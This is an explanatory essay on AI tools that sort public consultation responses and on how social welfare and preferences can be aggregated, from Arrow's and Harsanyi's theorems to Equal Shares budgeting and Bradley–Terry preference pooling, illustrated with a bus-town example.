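In the Department for Transport's tests of CAT on 11 questions, people labelled about 9,100 responses without seeing CAT's answers, and CAT scored 0.75. On seven questions from live projects, researchers corrected CAT's labels for 720 responses, and it scored 0.93. Because the questions differed, we cannot attribute the whole gap in scores to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. But people who had not seen CAT's answers left out an average of 29% of the labels it assigned,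 while those who corrected its labels rejected only 4%.

Anchoring also affects people who check other people's work. Two of the department's researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question and scored 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On two other questions, each researcher checked a tenth of the other's finished labels, and their agreement was 0.99.

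On the 50 responses that the researchers labelled separately, CAT's agreement with a human was 0.60, well below the researchers' agreement with each other, which was 0.77. But on each of eight questions that paid online workers had labelled, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. Whether software matches the human standard therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. DSIT's record of an early test of Consult shows a similar pattern. Consult chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for two policy advisers who had worked on the original consultation. Those two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

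All these scores measure how well software applies a list of themes that people have written or approved. When CAT had to produce its own list in the blind tests, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. In an earlier study cited by the department, models had to find the themes as well as apply them. The best F1 score was 0.45, because a model cannot label responses with a theme it has not listed.

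Despite this uncertainty, departments plan to check less. The UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (May 2025) reported that ministers expected to use Consult soon on major consultations without officials reviewing every response by hand. But according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and cannot take on new ones for now, ahead of a wider roll-out planned for 2027. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, had already rolled out CAT. The department's officials review the list of themes, but checking the individual labels is optional.

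### When models disagree

When a department checks few of the labels a model assigns, its results depend heavily on which model it chooses. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The researchers labelled 150 comments themselves as supporting or opposing the rule, and each model matched those labels 91 to 96% of the time.

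The models agreed far less about people's reasons. When each model named the main argument in its own words, all four agreed on 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. When the models chose from 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts, all four agreed on 29.9%. With those categories, their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%, so officials could get quite different summaries of the same comments depending on which model they used.

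The 1.4% depends on how finely the researchers grouped the labels. The 29.9% is harder to dismiss because the models used the same list, although each had to pick a single argument, whereas Consult can mark several. The study covers only one rule. Newer models may read comments more accurately, but Najera and colleagues argue that many comments support more than one reasonable reading. If so, some disagreement will remain however good the models become.

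They propose running several models and having people review the comments on which the models differ. CAT's developers had tried a simpler signal, the model's confidence in its own labels, but it was close to certainty for every label they tested, including those that reviewers thought wrong. CAT instead takes a majority vote among several models. Its first version used only models from Google's Gemini family, so the vote would not catch a misreading that those models share.

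Najera and colleagues also had a person label 40 of the comments, look at the models' labels and then reconsider. The person changed 21 labels, 12 of them to a framing that one of the models had used. One comment supported the rule because many families cannot afford healthy food. The person first wrote that the rule would improve the health of less affluent people, then changed this to the health of the population after seeing a quotation a model had picked out. Both labels are defensible, but the second leaves out which people in the population benefit, which anyone estimating welfare would want to know.

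### Tracing a theme back to its source

One remedy is to make the software show its evidence. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on practices such as manipulative web design and misleading influencer marketing. The consultation drew 4,325 responses. The system splits long documents into paragraphs, asks a language model which topics each paragraph raises, and requires it to quote the words that support each topic.

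The analysis produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations. When the researchers searched for the quotations in the source text, 99.1% matched and about 190 did not. An official can click from any topic to the paragraph it came from, so a wrong label is much easier to catch than in a table of counts.

A genuine quotation can still carry the wrong label. For example, "I'd take a night bus if the stops were lit" could be quoted to support either "demand for night buses" or "safety concerns". Checking quotations also doesn't identify what the model left out. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet systematically evaluated the quality of the topics.

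Researchers found that the most serious errors, and the hardest to fix, happen before the text reaches the model. If scanning software reads across two columns instead of down them, no later step can repair the text. A filter then skips paragraphs that look unimportant, and it works poorly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements. These losses affect attached documents, which mostly come from organisations, so an organisation's most specific proposals may be the most likely to be lost.

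The system found concerns that a fixed list of topics would have missed. The researchers gave it seven topics but let it add others, and 11.4% of its labels fell outside the seven. These included age verification and censorship by payment companies. The system also created 1,458 different new labels, many of them near-duplicates, which the researchers merged into 224. Their dashboard shows the topics before and after merging, so readers can check whether the merged concerns belong together.

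### The case for using software

Manual analysis has many of the same faults and takes far more time and money. In DSIT's early test, human labellers made procedural mistakes on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place. They needed six hours for work that took Consult three minutes. The Incubator for AI estimates that manual analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation. For the Water Commission, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70% of the total cost of a medium-sized consultation.

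For large consultations, human analysts sometimes label only a sample of the responses, whereas the software processes all of them. A resident whose comment nobody opens is worse off than one whose comment gets a slightly wrong label. (A later section discusses what public bodies owe to people who respond.)

The evaluators also checked whether the software works less well for some groups. At the DWP, Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences by age, ethnicity or first language. But its test used people recruited through an online research platform. Only seven of them had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or over, so the test provides little evidence about people who struggle with written forms.

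Twenty analysts will misread comments in different ways, so some of their errors will cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same error through a whole consultation, as Consult seems to have done with theme A in Scotland. Makinson and colleagues see an advantage in this consistency, since officials who notice a troublesome theme early can correct it everywhere.

### Why a theme count is not a preference

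Even perfect labels would not tell the bus town which plan its residents want. Suppose the council receives five comments:

| Comment | Night service | Daytime service | Plan favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I finish at the hospital at two and walk home for an hour. Please run night buses." | yes | | C |
| 2. "My mother's carer can't get home after her late shift. She needs a night bus." | yes | | C |
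| 3. "Night buses mean noise under my window. Put the money into daytime ones." | yes | yes | A |
| 4. "Night buses sound fine, but fix the daytime service first." | yes | yes | A |
| 5. "The 10.15 is always full. More daytime buses, please." | | yes | A |

Night service leads by four comments to three in a count of themes, but daytime plan A leads plan C by three to two in a count of favoured plans. An official could truthfully report either that night service was the most common theme or that most respondents favoured daytime buses. Another reader might take comment 4 as support for the mixed plan, B, which would leave no plan with a majority.

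A theme count records how many people raised a point, not how many hold it. The writer of comment 5 may support or oppose night buses but have been thinking only of the 10.15. The count also ignores how strongly people feel. Night workers in the town have far more at stake than daytime riders, yet comments 1 and 5 each add one to a total. The comments also don't show what people would give up. The hospital worker might or might not accept a higher fare, and the writer of comment 3 might put up with a single bus at midnight. The council would need to know all this before it could turn themes into value weights.

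The Department for Transport warns against reading a theme's frequency as the share of the public that holds a view, because people choose whether to respond. In its guidance, it prefers "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt". Yet CAT shows users a 95% confidence interval around each theme's share. The interval estimates how much the share would vary between similar samples of responses. It does not account for mislabelling or for differences between respondents and the public, so the share can be misleading even when the interval is narrow.

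Policy researchers seem to want something more modest from such tools. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 11 of them tried software that finds themes in online forums. They saw it as a quick, rough input to their research, and some distrusted the forums as a source because the people on them do not represent the wider population.

Free text is most useful for the reasons and facts it contains, and their value does not depend on how many people mention them. The Department for Transport accepts that a more common theme need not carry more weight in a decision, which is in tension with Makinson and colleagues' emphasis on rankings. If one resident points out that the last bus under plan C would leave ten minutes before the hospital shift ends, the council should change the timetable, even though "timetable clash" will rank last by number of mentions.

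## How should many people's welfare be combined into one score?

Even if the council knew how each of the 100 residents ranks the three bus plans, it would still need a rule for combining those rankings into one. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

### Arrow's theorem

Put in plain words, the five conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are:

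- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- It ranks all the options without going in circles. If the town ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the town.
- How the town ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person gets their way whatever everybody else wants.

If there are at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five.

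Majority preferences can form a cycle. In a town choosing among three plans, a third of the residents might rank them A, B, C, a third might rank them B, C, A, and a third might rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds would then prefer A to B, two-thirds would prefer B to C, and two-thirds would prefer C to A.

The Borda count avoids circles by giving points for each place in a ranking, say 2 for first and 1 for second, but it breaks the fourth condition. In the bus town, 55 daytime riders rank the plans A, B, C and 45 night workers rank them C, B, A, so A gets 110 points, B gets 100 and C gets 90. If the daytime riders now decide that B is worse than C, C gains 55 points and moves from last place to first with 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than C.

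In the real bus town, the plans run in order from daytime to night, and every resident likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting cannot go in circles when preferences have this shape. Arrow's theorem therefore does not prevent the council from ranking the plans by majority vote, but that ranking still ignores how much more the night workers have at stake.

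The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show how little information ordinal rankings provide. Arrow had assumed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen argued that a planner who wants to judge people's welfare may need such comparisons, even if an election can do without them. He also proved that the impossibility remains with cardinal utilities if each person's scale has its own unit and zero point.

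### What it takes to compare people

Different rules need different comparisons between people.

| What we can compare | Example | A rule this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of welfare | A night worker under plan A is worse off than a daytime rider under plan C | Judge each option by its worst-off person |
| Gains and losses | A night worker gains more from C than a daytime rider loses | Add up utilities |
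| Position above or below a fixed zero | A night worker without a bus falls below an agreed minimum | Count the people below the minimum |
| All of these | | Add up utilities after giving extra weight to low ones |

People dispute these comparisons partly because they disagree about what welfare is. If welfare is a feeling, only the person who has it can observe it directly. If it is getting what one wants, we could set everyone's favourite option at 1 and least favourite at 0. But this treats a person satisfied with cheap food as exactly as well off as a person who is satisfied only with caviar and gets it. (A later section discusses people who want little because they have learned to expect little.) Comparisons are easier if welfare consists of things like health and income, though somebody then has to decide which things count.

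The economist Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing welfare between people. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could serve as a common unit. The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that a more sensitive person would then count as gaining more from the same rise in income, because they would notice more of these small increases.

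Survey researchers face the same difficulty. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* asks whether one person's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, argue that if everyone used the scale differently, answers about life satisfaction would not track people's circumstances as well as they do. That is good evidence that people don't each use the scale in their own way, but the correlation could survive even if one group regularly rated their lives a point too high. A council that compares daytime riders with night workers needs to know about that kind of error.

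### From the sum to the minimum

If we accept the comparisons, we can choose from a whole family of social welfare functions called power means:

W = ((1/n) × the sum of uᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the utility of person i, and p sets how much the rule favours people who are badly off. With p = 1, W is the average utility, so it ranks options as the utilitarian rule does. As p falls, low utilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so W is defined as its limit, the nth root of the product of the utilities. As p approaches negative infinity, W approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

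In the bus town, C wins under all of these rules. It has the highest total, and its worst-off residents, the daytime riders at 0.25, do better than the worst-off under A (0) or B (0.20). The rules give different results in the following example, with three equal-sized groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 7.40 | 2 |
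| Policy Y | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 7.54 | 6 |

The sum is higher for X, while the sum of square roots (which gives the same ranking as p = 1/2) is higher for Y. The two policies tie when p is about 0.69. W is the level of utility that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the policy's actual outcome. With p = 1/2, X is as good as everybody having a utility of 6.09, and Y is as good as everybody having 6.32.

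The result of the square-root rule depends on where the scale's zero is. If we add 10 to every number in the table, each group gains or loses as much as before, and the plain sum is still one point higher for X. But the sum of square roots is now higher for X too, at 12.18 compared with 12.12. Anyone who uses such a rule therefore has to justify their choice of zero, which a utilitarian does not have to do.

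### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Bentham and his followers said little about why we should add up welfare rather than combine it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning choices with uncertain outcomes, and relies on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The theory measures a person's utility by the gambles they would accept. In the bus town's table, a night worker's utility under plan B is a quarter of the way from their utility under plan A (0) to that under plan C (0.80). The night worker should therefore find plan B exactly as good as a lottery with a 25% chance of plan C and a 75% chance of plan A.

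Harsanyi's theorem has three premises, which the philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states roughly as follows:

1. How good a lottery is for each person follows expected utility theory. It is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. How good a lottery is for society follows expected utility theory too.
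3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for society. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.)

It follows that we can express how good an option is for society as a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

with positive weights w.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit, which also works with buses. Suppose Ann and Bob would each like a bus stop outside their home. In lottery 1 the council tosses a coin and builds both stops on heads and neither on tails. In lottery 2 it builds Ann's stop on heads and Bob's on tails. Either way, each of them has a 50% chance of a stop, so by premise 3 the lotteries are equally good for the town. By premise 2, the average value of "both" and "neither" must then equal the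 average value of "only Ann" and "only Bob". If we set the value of "neither" at zero,

W(both) = W(only Ann) + W(only Bob).

The benefits add up. By a similar argument, the value of helping only Ann is her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

The theorem does not determine the weights. To make them equal, we need a further premise, such as that it makes no difference to society if two people swap levels of welfare. That premise makes sense only if we can compare their welfare, so Harsanyi still faces the problem of comparison. He thought that anyone who makes rational and impartial choices for society has to act as if they could compare people's welfare, even when they lack the facts to do it well.

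Harsanyi also asked what a rational stranger would choose with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. In the bus town, the stranger can expect a utility of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 from plan A and 0.4975 from plan C, which are the town's totals divided by its 100 residents. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for protecting the worst off, and denied that people in such a position should maximize average utility.

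### Fairness and the coin

Suppose the council can afford only one stop, and giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Bob. Premise 2 then implies that tossing a coin to decide is as good as giving the stop to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

The philosopher John Broome and others have replied that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Bob. If we include this in the outcome, "Ann gets the stop by decree" is worse than "Ann gets the stop by lot", and premise 2 still holds. But Bob's utility then depends on how the council decides as well as on what it builds, and a consultation about only the bus plans would collect no information on the effect of the decision method.

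Premise 3 has critics too. Lottery 1 always leaves Ann and Bob equal while lottery 2 never does, so somebody who values equality for its own sake will prefer lottery 1, even though it is no better for either person in advance. People can also agree on a gamble because their beliefs conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel would be good for them.

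### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen made a different objection in the 1970s. Even if the theorem is correct, the numbers it adds up are derived from gambles and need not measure welfare. The economist John Weymark gave this objection its standard form in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

Suppose that the figures for policies X and Y are amounts of welfare, and that each person should be cautious about risks to their own welfare, so that their utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their welfare. Y then has the higher sum of utilities, although X has more total welfare. All three of the theorem's premises hold, but the resulting rule gives priority to the worse off and is not utilitarian. The theorem does establish that, under impartiality, society should be exactly as cautious about inequality between people as each person should be about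 risks to their own welfare.

One could defend the utilitarian conclusion by arguing that people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare. But that would mean an even chance of doubling their welfare or losing all of it is just as good for a person as keeping what they have, which few people find plausible.

Greaves replies that the objection assumes welfare already had a precise scale that Harsanyi's numbers could fail to match. She thinks words like "well-being" were too vague to settle whether one gain is exactly twice another, and that gambles are a reasonable way to make them precise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to moving boxes in a warehouse. We may know that one box is bigger than another, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume until we choose a measure.

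The dispute continues partly because few people on either side had a reason to pursue it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) say that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. Harsanyi had considered only one set of utilities at a time. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem for a rule that must handle every possible set, and argued that this meets at least one of Sen's main objections. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but was not persuaded that this feature gives the sum of utilities the moral force Harsanyi claimed.

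Greaves's reply works best if nobody has another measure of welfare, but a public body often has one. Suppose a council measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The questionnaire fixes the scale, so the council still has a real choice between adding up the answers and adding up their square roots.

### Asking the public how much inequality matters

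Layard and Oparina put that choice to the British public in August 2025, through a survey of 2,068 adults by the polling company YouGov. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how people across the country had answered. They then said how important it is to raise somebody's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The researchers fixed the importance of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents moved a dial between 0 and 100 to rate each of the other steps.

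To summarise the answers, Layard and Oparina assumed that the value of an extra point is proportional to U^(−α), where U is the level a person starts from and α measures aversion to inequality. This is the power mean family again, with α = 1 − p. If α is 0, every point counts equally, and if α is very large, only the worst-off person matters. The median estimate was 0.48, close to 0.5, which would mean adding up the square roots of people's levels. In the table, the curve is set to 100 at the first step.

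| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Curve with α = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The curve matches the answers well at both ends, but people put more value on helping those in the middle than it implies.

Weights like these can change a decision. In the researchers' example, one policy raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy adds more points in total, but the first scores higher after weighting, 100,000 to 75,000.

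Estimates of α varied widely. Policies X and Y tie when α is about 0.31, and Y scores higher at the median respondent's α. X scores higher at the estimates for people who rated their own lives at 9 (0.24) or 10 (0.14) and for widowed respondents (0.17). The median estimate was 0.55 for people under 35 and 0.36 for people of 55 and over, though the two groups' means were nearly the same. Perhaps surprisingly, people in the richest households were more averse to inequality (0.54) than people in the poorest (0.44).

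About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. The estimate for this group was −0.10, because they tended to give every step the same value. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, the estimate was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low as a measure of what the public thinks. This is plausible, but people with more education found the questions clearer, so leaving out confused respondents would also give educated people more say.

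However, the sample had more dissatisfied people and fewer very satisfied people than Britain as a whole. According to figures shown to respondents, about 5% of people in Britain rate their lives at 4 or below and about 25% at 9 or 10. Among respondents, the shares were 20% and 10%. Since very satisfied people cared less about inequality, a sample with the national mix of satisfaction might have produced a lower figure.

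The form of the question matters even more than the choice of respondents. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. In their data, if raising somebody from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising somebody from 8 to 10 is worth about 2 to 13, depending on how one combines the respondents. In Layard and Oparina's data, it is worth more than 50. Studies of income show a similar pattern. Estimates of α are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, but range from 1 to over 3 when they choose between whole societies.

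Y scores higher than X under both British studies, so a council could rely on them for that decision. If two options scored more closely, the result could depend on the survey's wording. An earlier study of health, *Determining the parameters in social welfare function using stated preference data* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2010), also estimated a rule from the public's answers, but found that people respond differently to different kinds of inequality. A figure for life satisfaction may therefore not apply to bus travel.

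Cooper and colleagues' findings also bear on Harsanyi's link between risk and inequality, because their respondents were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Harsanyi could answer that people are inconsistent and should bring the two attitudes into line. But a council that used residents' personal gambles to choose its social welfare function would get a less egalitarian rule than the one those residents favour for society.

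### Inferring the rule from past decisions

A council could instead infer the rule behind policy makers' past decisions, somewhat as staff did with the old lung rules. Pardeshi and colleagues do this by finding the p in the power mean family that best fits past judgments. Their method can also estimate a separate weight for each person or group.

Besides everyone's utilities, the method needs the policy maker's verdicts, which can be scores for single options or choices between pairs. Each choice narrows the range of possible values for p. If everyone has equal weight and a council preferred Y (7, 6, 6) to X (10, 8, 2), its p must be below about 0.69. If it also preferred Z (9, 9, 5) to Y, its p must be above about −4.2. Values between these limits still range from a mild concern for the worse off to a very strong one.

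Pardeshi and colleagues prove how many examples are enough to find a rule that predicts new verdicts almost as well as the best rule in the family. If the weights are known, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people when the verdicts are pairwise choices, and does not grow at all when they are scores. If the weights are unknown, it grows with d log d, where d is the number of people, so going from 100 people to 1,000 multiplies it by about 15. If a known share ρ of the pairwise choices are wrong at random, the number needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when a tenth are wrong and 25 when four in ten are. A town council makes too few decisions to estimate a weight for every resident, but it might be able to estimate one for each of two or three groups.

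To test the method, the researchers used the models of 18 people involved with 412 Food Rescue as the source of utilities. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, used them to generate verdicts, added random errors and checked whether the method could recover both. It came closer with more examples and fewer errors. It had more trouble finding p from pairwise choices when p was negative (they used −1.62), probably because changing p then makes less difference to the predictions. So the method is least precise about how strongly a policy maker favours the worst off, which many people would most like to know. The test used no real policy maker's verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that real utilities would be estimates with their own errors.

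The main moral objection is that a rule learned from past decisions copies past bias. If the bus town's council had always chosen plans like A over plans like C, no value of p could explain this with equal weights for every resident, because C beats A under every power mean. The method would have to give night workers lower weights. Under the utilitarian rule, A overtakes C only when their weight falls below about 0.23.

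Whether this is harmful depends on what the council does with the result. Pardeshi and colleagues distinguish between understanding a policy maker and imitating one. A councillor who sees the figure of 0.23 learns of the bias and can change course, whereas software that applies it to the next timetable will keep neglecting the night workers. The researchers suggest that restricting the search to power means reduces the ethical risk, because power means follow from reasonable axioms. But this does little to prevent bias if the weights are free to vary, because the biased rule in this example is a weighted power mean.

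### A steady minority and the Method of Equal Shares

Maximising even an unbiased sum can leave the same people with nothing every time. Suppose the bus town makes ten decisions, and each can give one unit of utility either to every daytime rider or to every night worker. Stakes are now equal, so the sum is always higher when the 55 daytime riders benefit. They end up with ten units each and the night workers with none, for a total of 550. Taking turns would give everybody five units, for a total of only 500.

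Replacing the sum with a sum of square roots helps only if the council adds up what each person has received over all ten decisions before taking the root. Taking turns then scores 100 × √5 = 224, compared with 55 × √10 = 174 for always siding with the majority. If the council applies the square root to each decision separately, 55 still beats 45. Adding up across decisions requires a record of what each person has received, which few public bodies keep.

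Participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, have the same problem. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Democracy Technologies (2023) gives the example of a city where 51% vote for climate projects and 49% for community projects, and the 49% get nothing.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal, notional share of the budget. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, and they split the cost. In its simplest form, the method considers the most popular projects first.

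Suppose the bus town has £100,000 for small projects that cost £25,000 each. The 55 daytime riders vote for four daytime projects, and the 45 night workers vote for four night projects. The standard method funds all four daytime projects. Under Equal Shares, each resident controls £1,000, so the riders have £55,000 and can pay for two projects, while the night workers have £45,000 and can pay for one. That leaves £25,000 unspent, so the council raises everyone's share on paper until the money is used. At about £1,112 each, the night workers can afford a second project but the riders still cannot afford a third, so the town builds two daytime projects and two night projects.

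Wieliczka in Poland was the first city to use the method, in April 2023, to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. The 6,586 voters could approve as many of the 64 projects as they liked, and 30 won. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, and that the average voter got 1.61 of them. Under the standard method, 28% would have got none, the average would have been 1.47, and the south of the municipality would have had no projects.

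Some popular projects lost. An educational nature trail cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left after spending part of their shares on other winners. In all, Equal Shares rejected four projects that the standard method would have funded and used the money for 11 others.

Aarau in Switzerland followed in June 2023, with 50,000 francs to spend and 1,800 voters. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that 17 of 33 projects won and that every district got something. The standard method would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025), a study of the Aarau vote, found that citizens prefer proportional methods. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues reran the votes in a library of past participatory budgets and concluded that Equal Shares would have been considerably fairer.

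The people who developed the method did much of this research. The comparisons also assume that voters would have filled in the same ballots under either rule. Counting how many of a voter's projects won favours a method that funds many cheap projects, even though five benches may do less for a neighbourhood than one health centre. The finding that fewer voters get nothing is more robust, although a voter who gets only a single bench is not counted as getting nothing.

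Equal Shares works because a budget can be divided, but the town must choose one of plans A, B and C. The compromise, plan B, has much less total utility than C. The method also gives every voter the same amount to spend, whatever they have at stake. A night worker who could lose a job for lack of a bus controls £1,000, the same as a daytime rider who would like a nicer shelter.

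## What do ballots reveal about how much people care?

Ballots don't show how much night workers have at stake, so a council that wants to give them more weight on that basis has to find out another way. In the bus town, majority voting and the Borda count both pick A, although C has by far the highest total utility.

The council would receive the same rankings if the night workers barely cared, with utilities of 0.30 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.37 for C. A would then have the highest total, 35.5, and the council would be right to build it.

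### How inconsistent choices reveal intensity

People misread questions or feel differently on different days, and they slip more often when two options are nearly as good as each other. A random utility model uses this pattern. It assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the gap between their utilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is widely used according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,

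P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

β measures how closely choices follow utility. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the better option. With β = 5, the bus town's residents would choose as follows.

| | Gap in utility | Chance of choosing the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime rider, A or B | 0.05 | 56% |
| Daytime rider, A or C | 0.15 | 68% |
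| Night worker, B or A | 0.20 | 73% |
| Night worker, C or A | 0.80 | 98% |

We can also infer the gaps from the choices, because the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap. A night worker chooses B over A with odds of 2.7 to 1 (logarithm 1) and C over A with odds of about 55 to 1 (logarithm 4). The gap between C and A is therefore four times the gap between B and A, which is cardinal information that no ranking contains.

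Statisticians usually fit the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If a night worker chose B over A on 73 of 100 occasions, the likelihood would be p⁷³(1 − p)²⁷, where p is the probability of choosing B. This likelihood is highest at p = 0.73, so the estimate of β times the gap is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 0.99, close to the true value of 1.

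The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain. For the ranking C, B, A,

P(C, B, A) = e^(βu(C)) ÷ (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B)) + e^(βu(C))) × e^(βu(B)) ÷ (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))).

With β = 5, a night worker gives this ranking with probability 0.94 × 0.73 = 0.68. A daytime rider, who has less at stake, gives the ranking A, B, C with probability only 0.28.

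Even an unlimited number of choices wouldn't reveal the zero point or unit of a person's scale. Choices depend only on the gaps between options multiplied by β, so someone with gaps twice as large and a β half as large would choose in the same way. If a night worker answers more consistently than a daytime rider, the night worker may care more or may read forms more carefully.

Analysts can avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same β. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do so when they estimate each person's utilities separately and then add them up. They also assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, so they can learn from answers about many different cases instead of repeating one question a hundred times. They apply the method to people's choices about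 kidney allocation and food donations, among others. Assuming a common β simplifies the statistics, but it also compares welfare between people in a way that their choices cannot confirm.

### What happens when answers are pooled

A consultation rarely collects enough answers from each person for this, so analysts often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores then rank the options in the same order as the Borda count.

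Suppose the bus town's residents compare the plans in pairs and always choose the one that is better for them. A gets 55% of the choices against B and 55% against C, and B gets 55% against C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C, so the model picks A.

The proof is short if every pair comes up equally often. When the model fits as well as it can, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. An option's predicted share also rises with its score, so an option that won more often must have a higher score. The share of wins is the Borda count divided by a constant, which is 200 in this example. A, B and C have 110, 100 and 90 points, so they won 55%, 50% and 45% of their comparisons.

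Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about other things than a grant for poor students. A model that learns from all the users' pooled choices mentions the grant less, which helps the majority a little and hurts the poorer students a lot. The night workers are in the same position as the poorer students.

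Pooling also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to which options are listed. The council might add a near-copy of plan B that everyone ranks just below B. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B now wins with 200 points, against 165 for A, 135 for C and 100 for the copy, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three plans.

The example so far assumes that residents make no slips. If they instead choose with β = 5, C beats A with 62% of the choices and beats B with 64%, and the fitted scores rank the plans C, B, A, as the true totals do. The slips in effect give each group a weight that reflects its stake, because the riders' answers are nearly random and mostly cancel out, while the night workers nearly always favour C.

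This works only while people answer fairly unreliably. The more reliably they answer, the less their pooled answers show about how much they care. In the bus town, pooling picks C when β is below about 15, B when β is between about 15 and 45, and A when β is above about 45. At β = 15, a daytime rider chooses A over C nine times out of ten.

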